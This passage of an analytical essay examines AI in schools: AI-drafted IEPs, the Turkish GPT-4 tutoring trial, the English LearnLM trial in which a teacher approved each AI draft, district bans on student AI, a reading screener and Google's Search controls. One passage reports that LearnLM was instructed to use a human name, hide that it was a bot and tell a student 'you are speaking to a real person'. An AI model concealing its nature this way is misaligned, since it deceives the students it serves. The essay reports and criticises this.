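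Studies of AI-assisted goals are fairly encouraging. Coleman and Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia asked experienced special educators to rate goals that teachers wrote alone and goals written with ChatGPT's help, and found no statistically significant difference. In a 2024 University of North Carolina study, raters preferred the goals of teachers who had received advice on using ChatGPT to those of an untrained group. A 2026 literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* suggests that less experienced teachers gain most, but Common Sense Media considers these teachers the least able to spot a mistake. Because the studies rated the quality of goals, they cannot rule out the kind of difference between groups of students that Torney described.

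### How often teachers use AI for these plans

*Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports on a survey that the Center for Democracy & Technology ran between June and August 2025. Of the special education teachers surveyed, 57% had used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% the year before. The share who used it to write plans in full rose from 8% to 15%. The sample included 275 special education teachers, so the 57% figure could be off by about six points either way. Only 22% of all the teachers surveyed had received any training or guidance on risks such as inaccuracy and bias.

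Reports from 2026, including NPR's and the Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026), still rely on that survey. Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*, found that the share of all teachers using AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 and held steady through November 2026, so the share of special education teachers who draft plans with AI is probably still more than half. The survey did not cover behaviour plans for students without disabilities, such as Dani's.

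### The advice against AI drafting

Common Sense Media advises teachers not to generate IEPs, 504 plans, behaviour plans or progress reports with AI. In guidance issued in January 2025, Georgia also told educators to avoid using AI for IEPs, partly because a parent may feel that the plan is disconnected from the child.

But special education teachers have good reason to complain about paperwork. Mary Acebu, a California teacher, told NPR that writing three or four goals for one student used to take about 45 minutes. She now uses chatbots she built with a tool her district had vetted, checks everything they produce, and spends the time she saves with students. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports a similar saving across a whole district. A letter in Education Week's *AI Isn’t the Real Threat to Special Education* (2026) argues that impossible caseloads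 and staff shortages do more harm than AI drafting. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, 64% of the 336 parents whose children had an IEP or 504 plan thought that using AI to help develop one was a good idea.

A total ban therefore seems too broad. A teacher who has watched a student for months and knows what the goal should be can reasonably ask a model to word it so that progress can be measured. But a teacher who describes a child's aggression in a paragraph and asks a model how to respond is handing over the judgement that the plan is meant to record. Common Sense Media's advice is right for that use, and it matters most for the 15% who have AI write the whole plan.

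### Notice, explanation and appeal

Coleman and Waterfield recommend that teachers tell parents, students and the rest of the IEP team when they have used AI, mark which content it produced, and keep a record of their edits. IDEA does not expressly require these steps, but it does require a school to give written notice before changing a child's placement or services, including its reasons and the records it relied on. Gemini will also draft that notice, so the family could receive reasons that nobody on the team had.

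A real explanation has to come from the people who decided on the plan and refer to things the student did. Dani's might be that the shove followed teasing in the lunch queue, which would suggest a very different plan from seating Dani apart. Keeping what the teacher typed also helps. Administrators can retrieve Gemini conversations from Google's archive, so a district could give a family the original description, and the family could point out what was missing.

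NASET's journal describes an April 2026 ruling that shows how an appeal works. A kindergartner in Richmond, Virginia, whose parents had told the school that she had ADHD, punched a teacher and was suspended for ten days. Before a school removes a student for more than ten days, IDEA requires a team to decide whether a disability caused the behaviour. The team decided that the punch was retaliation rather than impulse, so the ADHD had not caused it. The parents requested a hearing, and the hearing officer found that the school should have held this review much earlier, because it had been sending the girl home early at least once a week and her teacher had reported concerns. The parents never responded to the district's appeal, but a federal court still upheld that finding. It cancelled an independent evaluation that the officer had ordered. The case involved no AI, but it depended on what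 adults had seen and done over several months, which a short description given to a model would not include.

Families and their lawyers are also using AI in these disputes. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, reports that a technical assistance centre has published a guide for parents who want to use it. In May 2026 a federal court in Utah ordered a family's lawyer to pay the school district $7,000 for citing cases that an AI had invented. The lawyer had cited them to argue that the family could bring claims from before IDEA's two-year limit, which the court rejected. A family that learns late how a school wrote its child's plan may face the same limit.

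Dani has no IEP and would have far weaker rights. FERPA's right to seek a correction covers only records that are inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses a correction, parents can request a hearing, and if they lose, they can add their own statement to the file. Dani's parents could dispute the description of the shove, but probably not the decision to seat Dani apart. European law might not protect Dani better, because its limit on automated decisions applies only when no person has a real influence on the result. A school could give every student the same protection through its own policy. It could tell the family about any behaviour plan, let the student comment before the plan goes into the file, name someone other than the teacher who can change it, and delete it after a year unless someone renews it.

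Even a successful appeal would correct only one plan. Dani's parents cannot see the plans that other families received, so they cannot find out whether the tool writes harsher plans for Latino students. Only the district or the vendor can compare enough plans to check.

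## Tutoring trials in Turkey and England: help, dependence and human supervision

An AI tutor could protect a student's privacy, treat all students equally and still leave that student worse at maths. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Turkish high school in which students who practised with a plain chatbot did better while they had it but worse once they had to work alone. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but the experiment took place in autumn 2023 and used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2025, Google DeepMind and Eedi, a British company with a maths platform for schools, tested a more cautious design in which a teacher approved every AI message before a student saw it.

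### Three ways to practise

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the Turkish paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports that nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session the teacher went over a topic at the board, the students practised problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely matched a practice problem.

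The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes used their notes and textbooks, and others also had laptops with one of two GPT-4 chatbots. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT, and its instructions contained little more than the problem and a request to help the student solve it. GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solution, a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and a direction to give hints but never the full solution.

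In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot would usually solve it for a student who asked. GPT Tutor had instructions to first ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2 instead of 2/3, it was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

The school had already placed students in classes at random, except in its honours classes, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. They assigned whole classes to the three kinds of practice and hired outside graders to mark the work.

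### Better practice, worse exams

The table gives scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor (GPT Tutor) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the harm, but almost none of the practice gain carried over to the exam, where the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about two points.

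The 17% figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and other differences. The simpler comparison the researchers registered in advance gives a drop of 3.5 points, or 11%. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss would fade or grow over time.

Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-4 lowered exam scores by teaching wrong methods, though it often made mistakes. When they asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. Students' practice scores were lower on problems where it often used a wrong method. If students had learned that method, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problem, but the study did not detect this. Arithmetic errors, which a careful reader could have caught, lowered practice scores about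 as much as wrong methods did.

The more likely explanation is that students copied answers. In the last session, 62% of opening messages to the plain chatbot asked for the answer or repeated the question. By then, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was the student's own attempt at an answer.

This suggests that a newer model would not remove the problem. Models in 2026 rarely get such problems wrong, which makes them easier to copy from. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer study modes that hold back answers as GPT Tutor did, but students can usually turn them off with a click, which the Turkish students could not do.

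### Why willing use is weak evidence

The exam measured autonomy in the sense of thinking and working unaided. One objection is that this ability matters less if students will always have AI, just as long division matters less now that we have calculators. Bastani and colleagues reply that students who relied on GPT-4 could not, or did not, catch its errors. That argument has weakened as models have improved. A stronger concern for thirteen-year-olds is that later maths builds on earlier maths. A student who never learns to find a slope will struggle to judge whether a graph, a loan offer or an AI's answer makes sense, and will have fewer courses to choose from.

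Students who had used the plain chatbot did not notice the loss. In surveys after each exam, they rated their learning and performance no lower than the textbook group rated its own. Students who had used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, although the two groups' scores were about the same.

Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help during the exam, about two minutes more in the plain chatbot group and nearly four in the GPT Tutor group. This was sensible, since AI would have raised their marks. Students may want a tool because it gets the work done, so their wanting it is weak evidence that they are learning. Parents and teachers who see only the finished homework would also be misled, because the homework does improve.

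Dani's willingness to use a tutor is therefore not enough to decide whether Dani should have it. It still matters, because a student who dislikes a tool may stop trying. But to find out whether the tool helps, a school has to give students some work to do without it and compare their results with those of similar students who never had it.

### A teacher behind every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports on the English trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools that already used Eedi for an hour of maths a week. For seven weeks in May and June 2025, students received help when they answered the first question on a topic incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a short written hint matched to their mistake and the other 74 to get a live text chat.

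Seventeen qualified teachers worked as online tutors for these chats. When a chat began, the software randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. In supervised chats, LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. It drafted a reply, and the tutor approved it, edited it or wrote a new one.

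LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes messages with only one or two characters edited, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. Tutors most often made larger edits because LearnLM kept asking students to explain themselves after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Tutors also added personal touches, such as greeting a student they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier chats. Giving it one would mean keeping the kind of learner record that raises the privacy problems in Dani's case.

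McKee and colleagues report no harmful messages and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. The true error rate may be higher, because the reviewers searched only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed and would have missed any errors in drafts sent to students unchanged.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try | Right on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
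| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor's approval | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The two kinds of chat helped students correct their mistakes about equally well, and both worked much better than the hint. The second try is a weak test of learning because the student has just discussed that question. The first question of the next topic is a better test because students answered it without help. On that question, students did 5.5 points better after supervised LearnLM than after human tutoring, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. McKee and colleagues estimated a 93.6% chance that LearnLM was better. Their analysis seems to count each chat as a separate observation, although all the chats came from the same 74 students, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

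The comparison between chats and hints is also less reliable than the comparison between LearnLM and the human tutors. Students could cancel a chat and get a hint instead, and the researchers counted those who cancelled before it started as having had a hint. If the students who cancelled were less motivated, the chats will look more effective than they were. This should not affect the comparison between LearnLM and the human tutors, because students did not know which they were getting.

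The trial is good evidence that a teacher with AI drafts can tutor at least as well as a teacher without them. It doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone, because no student got an unchecked message. Staff of Google and Eedi ran the study, and both companies stand to gain from a good result.

### What supervision costs

Tutors in the trial switched between the two kinds of chat, so McKee and colleagues could not measure how much time LearnLM saved. They ran a small simulation afterwards, in which six tutors played students and started a new chat every minute while six others tried to keep up. Each run ended when a tutor pressed a button marked "HELP" or a "student" had waited more than a minute.

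Tutors working alone could handle 2.3 chats at once, and tutors supervising LearnLM could handle 3.5. The supervised chats took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so tutors could complete about 35 chats an hour alone and 41 with LearnLM. At a typical British tutoring rate of £35.29 an hour, each chat cost 99.7p alone and 86.1p with LearnLM, a saving of about 14%.

The AI accounts for less than half a penny of that 86p, and the tutor's time for nearly all the rest. Tutoring therefore can't get much cheaper while a tutor approves every message, but removing the tutor would cut the cost by more than 99%. A company or district under financial pressure will be tempted to use the supervised trial to justify buying an unsupervised product.

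Approving drafts is also hard to sustain. A supervised chat involved about eight drafts, so a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would have roughly 11 seconds per draft to read the student's message, follow the maths and judge the tone. That rate is for tutors working at their limit. During the trial, the 74 students had 971 chats in seven weekly lessons, or nearly two per student per lesson. At that rate, a class of 30 would need about 56 chats an hour, which is more than one full-time supervisor could manage, and the class teacher is already busy teaching.

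Tutors approve more drafts when the drafts are good, but also when they are tired, so the approval rate can't show whether they are still paying attention. The Eedi tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, often for subtle reasons, so they were probably reading with care. In the feedback study by Borchers and colleagues, nearly half of the teachers never changed a comment. A district could test its supervisors by adding a few wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many they stop.

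A cheaper arrangement would have a person check only the messages that software flags as risky, plus a random sample of the rest. One adult could then oversee many more students, but safety would depend on the flagging software, which the English trial did not test. The Eedi tutors were also on call only during lessons, so nobody would have been there at 9:40 p.m. to read Dani's remark about the fight at home.

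### Newer evidence on dependence

Large summaries of research on AI in education are a poor guide. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The audit found that all 39 reported positive effects and that they had serious flaws. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports the same verdict.

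Stanford University's SCALE Initiative is more selective, counting only studies that can separate a tool's effect from other causes, mostly by assigning students at random. By November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had found 52 such studies, up from the 20 that Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026) had counted in March in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. Forty-two of the 52 concerned tools that students use. Five of the new studies took place in American schools, but most of the rest involved university students, so their results may not apply to children.

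Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, although neither use helps consistently. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Those with AI did better on unaided tests, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use AI, so those who asked it for explanations may have been keener to learn.

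This result seems to contradict the Turkish one, since both groups used a general chatbot. The tasks may explain the difference. The Turkish students had already heard the lesson and needed practice, which the chatbot did for them. The Middlebury students needed information, and those with AI spent more of their time reading and searching for it.

Researchers have also looked for dependence outside experiments. On a maths platform that American schools and colleges use, one group compared text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. According to Walker and colleagues, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems after ChatGPT appeared, and did worse on them in supervised tests. FutureEd quotes one of the researchers, Rismanchian, who worries that the same "cognitive surrender" is happening in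 writing and science. The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, but it is hard to think of another change that would have affected one kind of problem and not the other.

Tools designed to prevent dependence have had modest results. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which Alp Sungu of the Turkish experiment also worked on, reports a trial of AI help inside a maths practice program. Students with AI help were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. On a later test, the clearest gains came when the program also made students practise until they had three correct answers in a row, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on the material practised first. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes further work by the Turkish group on tutors that imitate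 good human instructors.

Other trials in the SCALE review found no immediate benefit from AI tutors over ordinary materials, and nobody has yet shown that a gain lasts longer than a few weeks. Some officials see this lack of evidence as a reason to keep AI away from students. The review also supports the Turkish finding about students' judgement. In several university studies, AI made the work more pleasant or less tiring, but students didn't learn more.

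### Weaker students

In the Turkish trial, AI helped weaker students most, but only while they could use it. Supporters of AI tutors often hope for this pattern because struggling students are the least likely to have a private tutor. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 18 points for students with below-average earlier grades and by about 10 points for the rest. Both AI tools narrowed the spread of practice scores within classes, but neither narrowed the spread of exam scores. The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by about 4 points for weaker students and 7 for stronger ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

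A teacher who looked only at assisted work would have seen weaker students catching up. In Dani's case, the agent would raise its estimate of mastery and stop alerting the teacher, and Dani could arrive at the exam with the same gaps as before.

The English trial does not answer the question, because McKee and colleagues do not report separate results for weaker students. LearnLM was instructed to use "brief, simple language" with students whose quiz score the platform predicted would be below 50%, and to help those predicted to score 80% or more with more advanced concepts. This may be good teaching, but a wrong prediction could lower the goal for a student who only had a bad week. Between 2% and 11% of students at the five schools spoke English as an additional language, below the national average, so the trial is also a poor guide to how such a tutor would serve students like Dani's classmate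 from Honduras.

Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students. In one study they review, the people who learned most from a general chatbot were those best at writing prompts and checking its answers, which would tend to favour students who were already ahead. Another trial gave teachers a general AI assistant, and achievement fell among the students of lower-performing teachers. Earlier trials found that less experienced tutors gained most from AI, but those tutors got specific suggestions during a session. A general assistant leaves more for the teacher to judge, so it may be least helpful to teachers with the weakest judgement.

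### Correcting the lesson instead of the message

A teacher can also check AI material once, before the lesson, and use it with a whole class. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* reports on a November 2026 account of this approach by Candace Walkington, an education professor at Southern Methodist University in Texas. Walkington and colleagues followed seven middle-school maths teachers, with 521 students between them, who used ChatGPT to rewrite problems around their students' interests.

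ChatGPT suggested the video game Minecraft for a lesson on circles, although almost everything in the game is made of square blocks. The teachers caught mistakes like this because they knew the maths. They knew less about popular culture, and asked ChatGPT which online streamers were popular and whether children still ate Takis, a brand of snack. The resulting problems were often too general for the students, who wanted ones about a particular game or character.

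The teachers spent extra time correcting what ChatGPT produced. Walkington told Aniefuna that there is no simple answer to whether the time is worth it. Each correction can at least serve 30 students or more, whereas an Eedi tutor's edit in the English trial served one. But an error the teacher misses reaches the whole class. Checking lessons in advance also protects privacy, since a teacher can ask for problems about football without telling the software anything about who likes it. However, nobody adapts the problem to one student's mistake, which is what makes a tutor useful.

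Students may object to AI-generated lessons even when the material is good. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports from the SCALE review that students can lose motivation when they know their teachers used AI. This gives schools a reason not to tell students. But if students try less hard once they know, they care who prepared their lesson, and a school that hides its use of AI relies on effort they might not otherwise have given.

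### What students and parents could refuse

The researchers in the English trial asked students for their consent and told them that their tutors "might rely on AI support". After that, the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. LearnLM's instructions gave it a human first name and told it not to let students know it was a bot or use the word "AI". One of the model replies to a rude student read "please remember you are speaking to a real person!"

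McKee and colleagues had a good scientific reason for the identical screens, because students who knew which chats used AI might have behaved differently in them. A teacher also read every message and took responsibility for it, so in some sense a real person was speaking. But a student who heard that tutors might rely on AI support would probably imagine a teacher looking something up, and LearnLM wrote most of the messages word for word. The researchers could have told students, "In some chats an AI writes the messages and a teacher checks them, and we won't tell you which," without compromising the experiment. If a company later removed the teacher and kept the instructions, the line about a real person would be a lie.

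Students in England could refuse in practice by cancelling any chat, even before it began, and they then got the written hint at once. An independent committee at Google DeepMind reviewed the plan, though the company has an interest in the result. McKee and colleagues do not mention asking parents for consent, but someone may have done so. British researchers usually ask parents as well when participants are under 16.

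Students in Turkey had less room to refuse. The researchers assigned whole classes at random, kept every message that students sent to the chatbots, and linked each login to a student number. Their 2024 account of the procedure mentions neither consent nor a way to decline, although the school may have handled this separately. Students could have chosen not to use the chatbot, but marks for the practice counted towards their final grades, so refusing would probably have lost them marks. Students in the textbook classes, who had no say in their assignment either, scored less than half as much in practice as those with GPT Tutor, so unless the school adjusted the marks, the assignment affected their grades.

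American research rules might not have required consent for such an experiment. They exempt research in ordinary educational settings on normal teaching practices that are unlikely to harm students' chance to learn the required material. Researchers might have thought in 2023 that a practice chatbot met that description, but the exam results suggest the plain version did not.

There is a good argument against making consent rules for trials much stricter. A school can give the same plain chatbot to every student for a year without running a trial or asking families, and no one will find out whether the students learned less. Bastani and colleagues gave it to about 240 students for four sessions and found a harm that other schools can now avoid. If consent rules make testing a tool harder than buying it, schools will buy more tools without testing them.

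That argument supports letting schools run trials without a signed form from every parent, but it does not justify failing to inform families. Schools can tell students and parents in advance what a trial will compare and store, keep the experimental work out of students' grades, and offer anyone who declines an ordinary way to practise. The English trial came close to offering such an alternative with a hint that a person had written in advance.

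## New York and Los Angeles pause student AI, and Google ties AI to Search

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States went beyond letting students decline AI and made schoolwork without it the rule for most of them. Los Angeles announced on 1 September that it had blocked generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) for every student. New York City announced a one-year pause for younger students the next day. Neither restriction covers teachers' own use of AI. Two months later Google, which supplies much of the software these students use, announced that a school wanting no AI at all would also have to give up Google Search.

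### Two policies for different ages

New York's pause covers generative AI that students use directly, from the city's classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. That is roughly 600,000 children, according to *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an essay by Casap, a former Google executive who opposes such bans. High schools can continue as before.

The Los Angeles block covers every grade, but only on district-issued laptops and tablets. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that it applies for the 2026–27 school year. Previously, students could use district-approved AI tools once they were 13, had taken lessons in responsible online behaviour and had reviewed the district's rules.

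The Los Angeles block therefore took approved tools away mainly from teenagers, while New York's pause mostly affects younger children. Sixteen-year-olds lost access only in Los Angeles. Los Angeles had not approved chatbots for ten-year-olds, so on paper only those in New York lost access. Dani, who is thirteen and in eighth grade, would have lost it in either city.

A Los Angeles school district spokesperson told Merod that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed how it uses AI in teaching and what safeguards it needs. The tutoring trials are another reason for both cities to pause student AI. The Turkish students who learned less with a plain chatbot did not notice, so schools cannot count on students to report the problem.

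But if nobody tests AI tutors in New York's elementary and middle schools this year, the city will know little more in September 2027 about how they affect its own students than it did when the pause began. It could learn more by allowing a few supervised trials with willing families, and the results would be easier to interpret while other students are not using AI in class.

### Who decided, and who was asked

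New York's mayor controls the city's schools and appoints the chancellor who runs them, so the pause came from an official voters can remove. Parents such as Kelly Clancy had campaigned for it, and the city's teachers' union supports it.

In Los Angeles, an elected school board sets policy, but district officials imposed the block. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that it surprised both the board and parents. The district was inviting opinions at the time, as a new committee was about to start work. On the morning of 1 September, Dale explained in *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (2026) how readers could help decide the rules. Officials announced the same day that software was already blocking the tools. The committee first met on 2 September.

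Officials could defend blocking the tools before writing rules for them, because a district can quickly lift a block but can't recall conversations that students have already typed into a vendor's system. But the block changed the committee's task from writing rules for tools that students were using to deciding whether to bring those tools back. If the committee cannot agree, the block may stay. By 13 November, at least one board member, Kelly Gonez, was praising the two cities for taking a strong stand.

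Parents are also campaigning in Los Angeles, where Schools Beyond Screens, a group founded by Lila Byock, wants educational value to determine which technology students use. Campaigners in New York asked for a rule covering every child, whereas the Lower Merion families want to withdraw only their own children from school devices. A rule for everyone means that teachers don't have to prepare separate work and no child is the only one without a tablet, but it also overrides parents who would have consented.

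Students almost certainly had no part in the Los Angeles decision, since even the board learned of it late. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard, but it does not bind American districts. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports that the restrictions drew mixed reactions from students and education experts.

Most teenagers use AI for schoolwork, yet most students also think it is eroding their critical thinking. Both can be reasonable, because a student who writes without a chatbot risks a lower mark if classmates hand in essays polished by one. Each student then has a reason to use AI even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Such students might vote for a ban even though they would never give up AI alone. A student's use of AI is therefore weak evidence of consent to it, though a student who dislikes AI may not support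 a ban either.

### What a block on school devices leaves open

Blocking AI on school laptops solves that problem only during lessons. Common Sense Media's survey figures imply that about a quarter of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had already switched to a personal device to get around a school's block.

Students whose only computer belongs to the school can't get around the block. If Dani has a phone, Dani can ask a chatbot about the bike-shop problem at 9:40 p.m., under adult terms of service that no district has negotiated. A classmate without a phone gets no AI help. Whether that classmate is worse off depends on the chatbot, because a plain one may do the work that the student needs to practice. A well-designed tutor might have helped, and in that case the block widens the gap between the two students.

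Federal disability law requires schools to provide software that a student's individualized education program lists as a needed aid, and neither policy can cancel that duty. The harder cases involve students without such a plan, like Dani's classmate from Honduras, who may have relied on a chatbot to explain English instructions in Spanish.

### The reading screener in New Mexico

Casap's main example of what schools could lose in a backlash is Amira, a program that New Mexico uses to check how well young children read. A court ordered the state in 2018 to improve education for its most underserved students, and in 2025 officials turned to Amira. At first they required every district to use it three times a year from kindergarten through second grade.

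Amira uses speech recognition to flag hesitations, substituted words and errors in turning letters into sounds as a child of five or six reads aloud. Casap notes that this is not chatbot-style generative AI, so the New York and Los Angeles policies are not aimed at it. Casap worries that people will treat everything called AI as one thing and ban a reading test along with ChatGPT.

The evidence in Amira's favour is that it flags fewer children. In the last school year it marked 16.7% of New Mexico's first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the state's previous computer-based test. Casap argues that the old test wrongly labelled many children, often because their first language was not English. A rate of 45% is too high, since most estimates of how common dyslexia is fall between 5% and 20%.

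But a test can flag a believable share of children and still flag the wrong ones. As an example, we can compare three hypothetical tests on 1,000 first-graders, 170 of whom have dyslexia.

| Invented test | Children flagged | With dyslexia and flagged | With dyslexia and missed | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 167 | 150 | 20 | 17 |
| Random | 167 | 28 | 142 | 139 |
| Overcautious | 450 | 165 | 5 | 285 |

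The accurate test and the random one have the same flag rate, 16.7%. The overcautious test wastes specialists' time and wrongly labels hundreds of children, but it misses almost nobody. New Mexico's flag rate fell from 45% to 16.7%, which could reflect a move from the overcautious test to the accurate one, an improvement, or a move to a test that misses many children who need help. Specialists would have to assess a sample of children, including some Amira did not flag, to find out which happened.

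Accents and dialects make this more pressing. If speech recognition wrongly transcribes a word that a child read correctly, the program records a false reading error. Because the text is known in advance, engineers can reduce these errors by making the software favour the word on the page, but it will then also accept some words that the child misread. Children with unfamiliar accents could therefore be flagged too often or too rarely, depending on how the company tuned the software.

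Casap accepts that these tools sometimes fail with accents and speech differences, and wants companies to test for this and answer publicly. A 2020 study of other products gives an idea of how large the problem could be. Allison Koenecke, who later co-wrote *Don't Forget the Teachers*, and colleagues tested five large companies' speech-recognition systems on recorded interviews. The systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are old and the speakers were mostly adults, so the figures cannot be applied to Amira. A single statewide flag rate could hide a similar gap, which New Mexico could reveal by publishing separate results for children who speak Spanish or a Native American language at home.

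Parents in Santa Fe and Albuquerque mostly worried about privacy and about AI in general. Santa Fe and Los Alamos paused the screener because parents were concerned that Amira was using recordings of children commercially to train its products. Thirty-five state lawmakers wrote to the education department to ask what happens to the recordings. Their letter suggests that families had no clear public answer about what the company keeps, for how long and for what purpose.

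The American law COPPA lets a school authorise recordings for a reading test but not for a separate commercial purpose. If Amira trained products for other customers on these recordings, the schools' authorisation might not have covered that use.

Any district in New Mexico can now opt out of the screener. If a district keeps it, a parent can still use COPPA's right to stop further collection of their child's data. The child would then need another test, because the state requires schools to screen first-graders for dyslexia. A teacher can do that by listening to the child read, as teachers did before.

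Casap compares the opposition to refusing vaccines, with fear opposing settled science. The comparison fits the science of teaching children to read much better than it fits one company's software, whose accuracy is still in question. New Mexico's dispute began before the two cities acted, so their policies cannot have caused it. Requiring the company to delete each recording after scoring, with a separate opt-in for training, would have addressed the objection to commercial training while keeping the screener in use.

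Casap makes a stronger case about the alternative to AI, teachers' judgment. Casap grew up poor in New York with an Argentine mother and learned English at school, where teachers sorted such children by impression and kept no record that anyone could check. Outsiders can audit software for the same bias if the company lets them.

### Google's new terms for schools

In August 2026 Google announced that it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, its software for assigning and collecting schoolwork. Educators, parents and child-development experts objected, according to *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle. Keith (2026) reports in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that a Republican senator and a Democratic senator asked Google on 28 October to explain its research.

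On 3 November Google announced that, from early 2027, Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will all be off for school students' accounts until an administrator turns them on. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, set out the new controls in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026).

*Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), from the New York news site FingerLakes1.com, explains that an administrator can turn on Search and leave the Gemini chatbot off, contrary to the impression some early reports gave. But Google offers schools no version of Search without AI Overviews, which summarise an answer above the links, and AI Mode, which answers in conversation. A school that wants no generative AI must therefore turn Search off, and its students will see a message that Search is unavailable.

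Because everything is off by default, an administrator who ignores the new settings keeps the Gemini chatbot away from students, as the critics wanted, but also leaves students without Search. Nearly every district will therefore have to turn Search on, which will also turn on AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google will then be able to say that the school chose to enable these features, whatever the administrator thought of them.

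### Google's reasons

Google says it changed the controls because schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers asked for more control. On the missing option, Phillips told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*).

Google also plans to make the AI in Search behave more like a tutor through Guided Learning, which it planned to pilot in selected American schools in November. According to Google's description, quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026), if a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report, Search will prompt the student through the steps instead of going straight to the answer. This resembles the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial, which neither lowered nor raised exam scores.

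Guided Learning depends on Google's software recognising a search as homework. Dani's bike-shop problem would probably trigger it. A search for "why did Rome fall" might not, and the student could then read a ready-made summary instead of the text a history teacher had set. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* cites a Common Sense Media report that about three-quarters of American teenagers and children aged roughly 8 to 12 already use or come across such summaries.

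Google can probably separate the summaries from the links, because its search page has had a "Web" filter that shows only links since 2024. Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, also reports that Los Angeles has apparently been blocking AI Overviews since September with another company's app. Google could fairly reply that no version of Search is strictly free of AI, because it has used machine learning to rank links for years, but the schools are objecting to generated answers, which Google could leave out.

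Cost is a better argument against a separate version for schools, since maintaining one takes money and Google provides its basic school software free. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that José Antonio Bowen, a former college president who advises on classroom technology, suspects that combining AI with everything else reduces Google's internal costs. He argues that savings that make sense for Google elsewhere may not suit a school, where students are supposed to work out the answer.

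### The accusation of coercion

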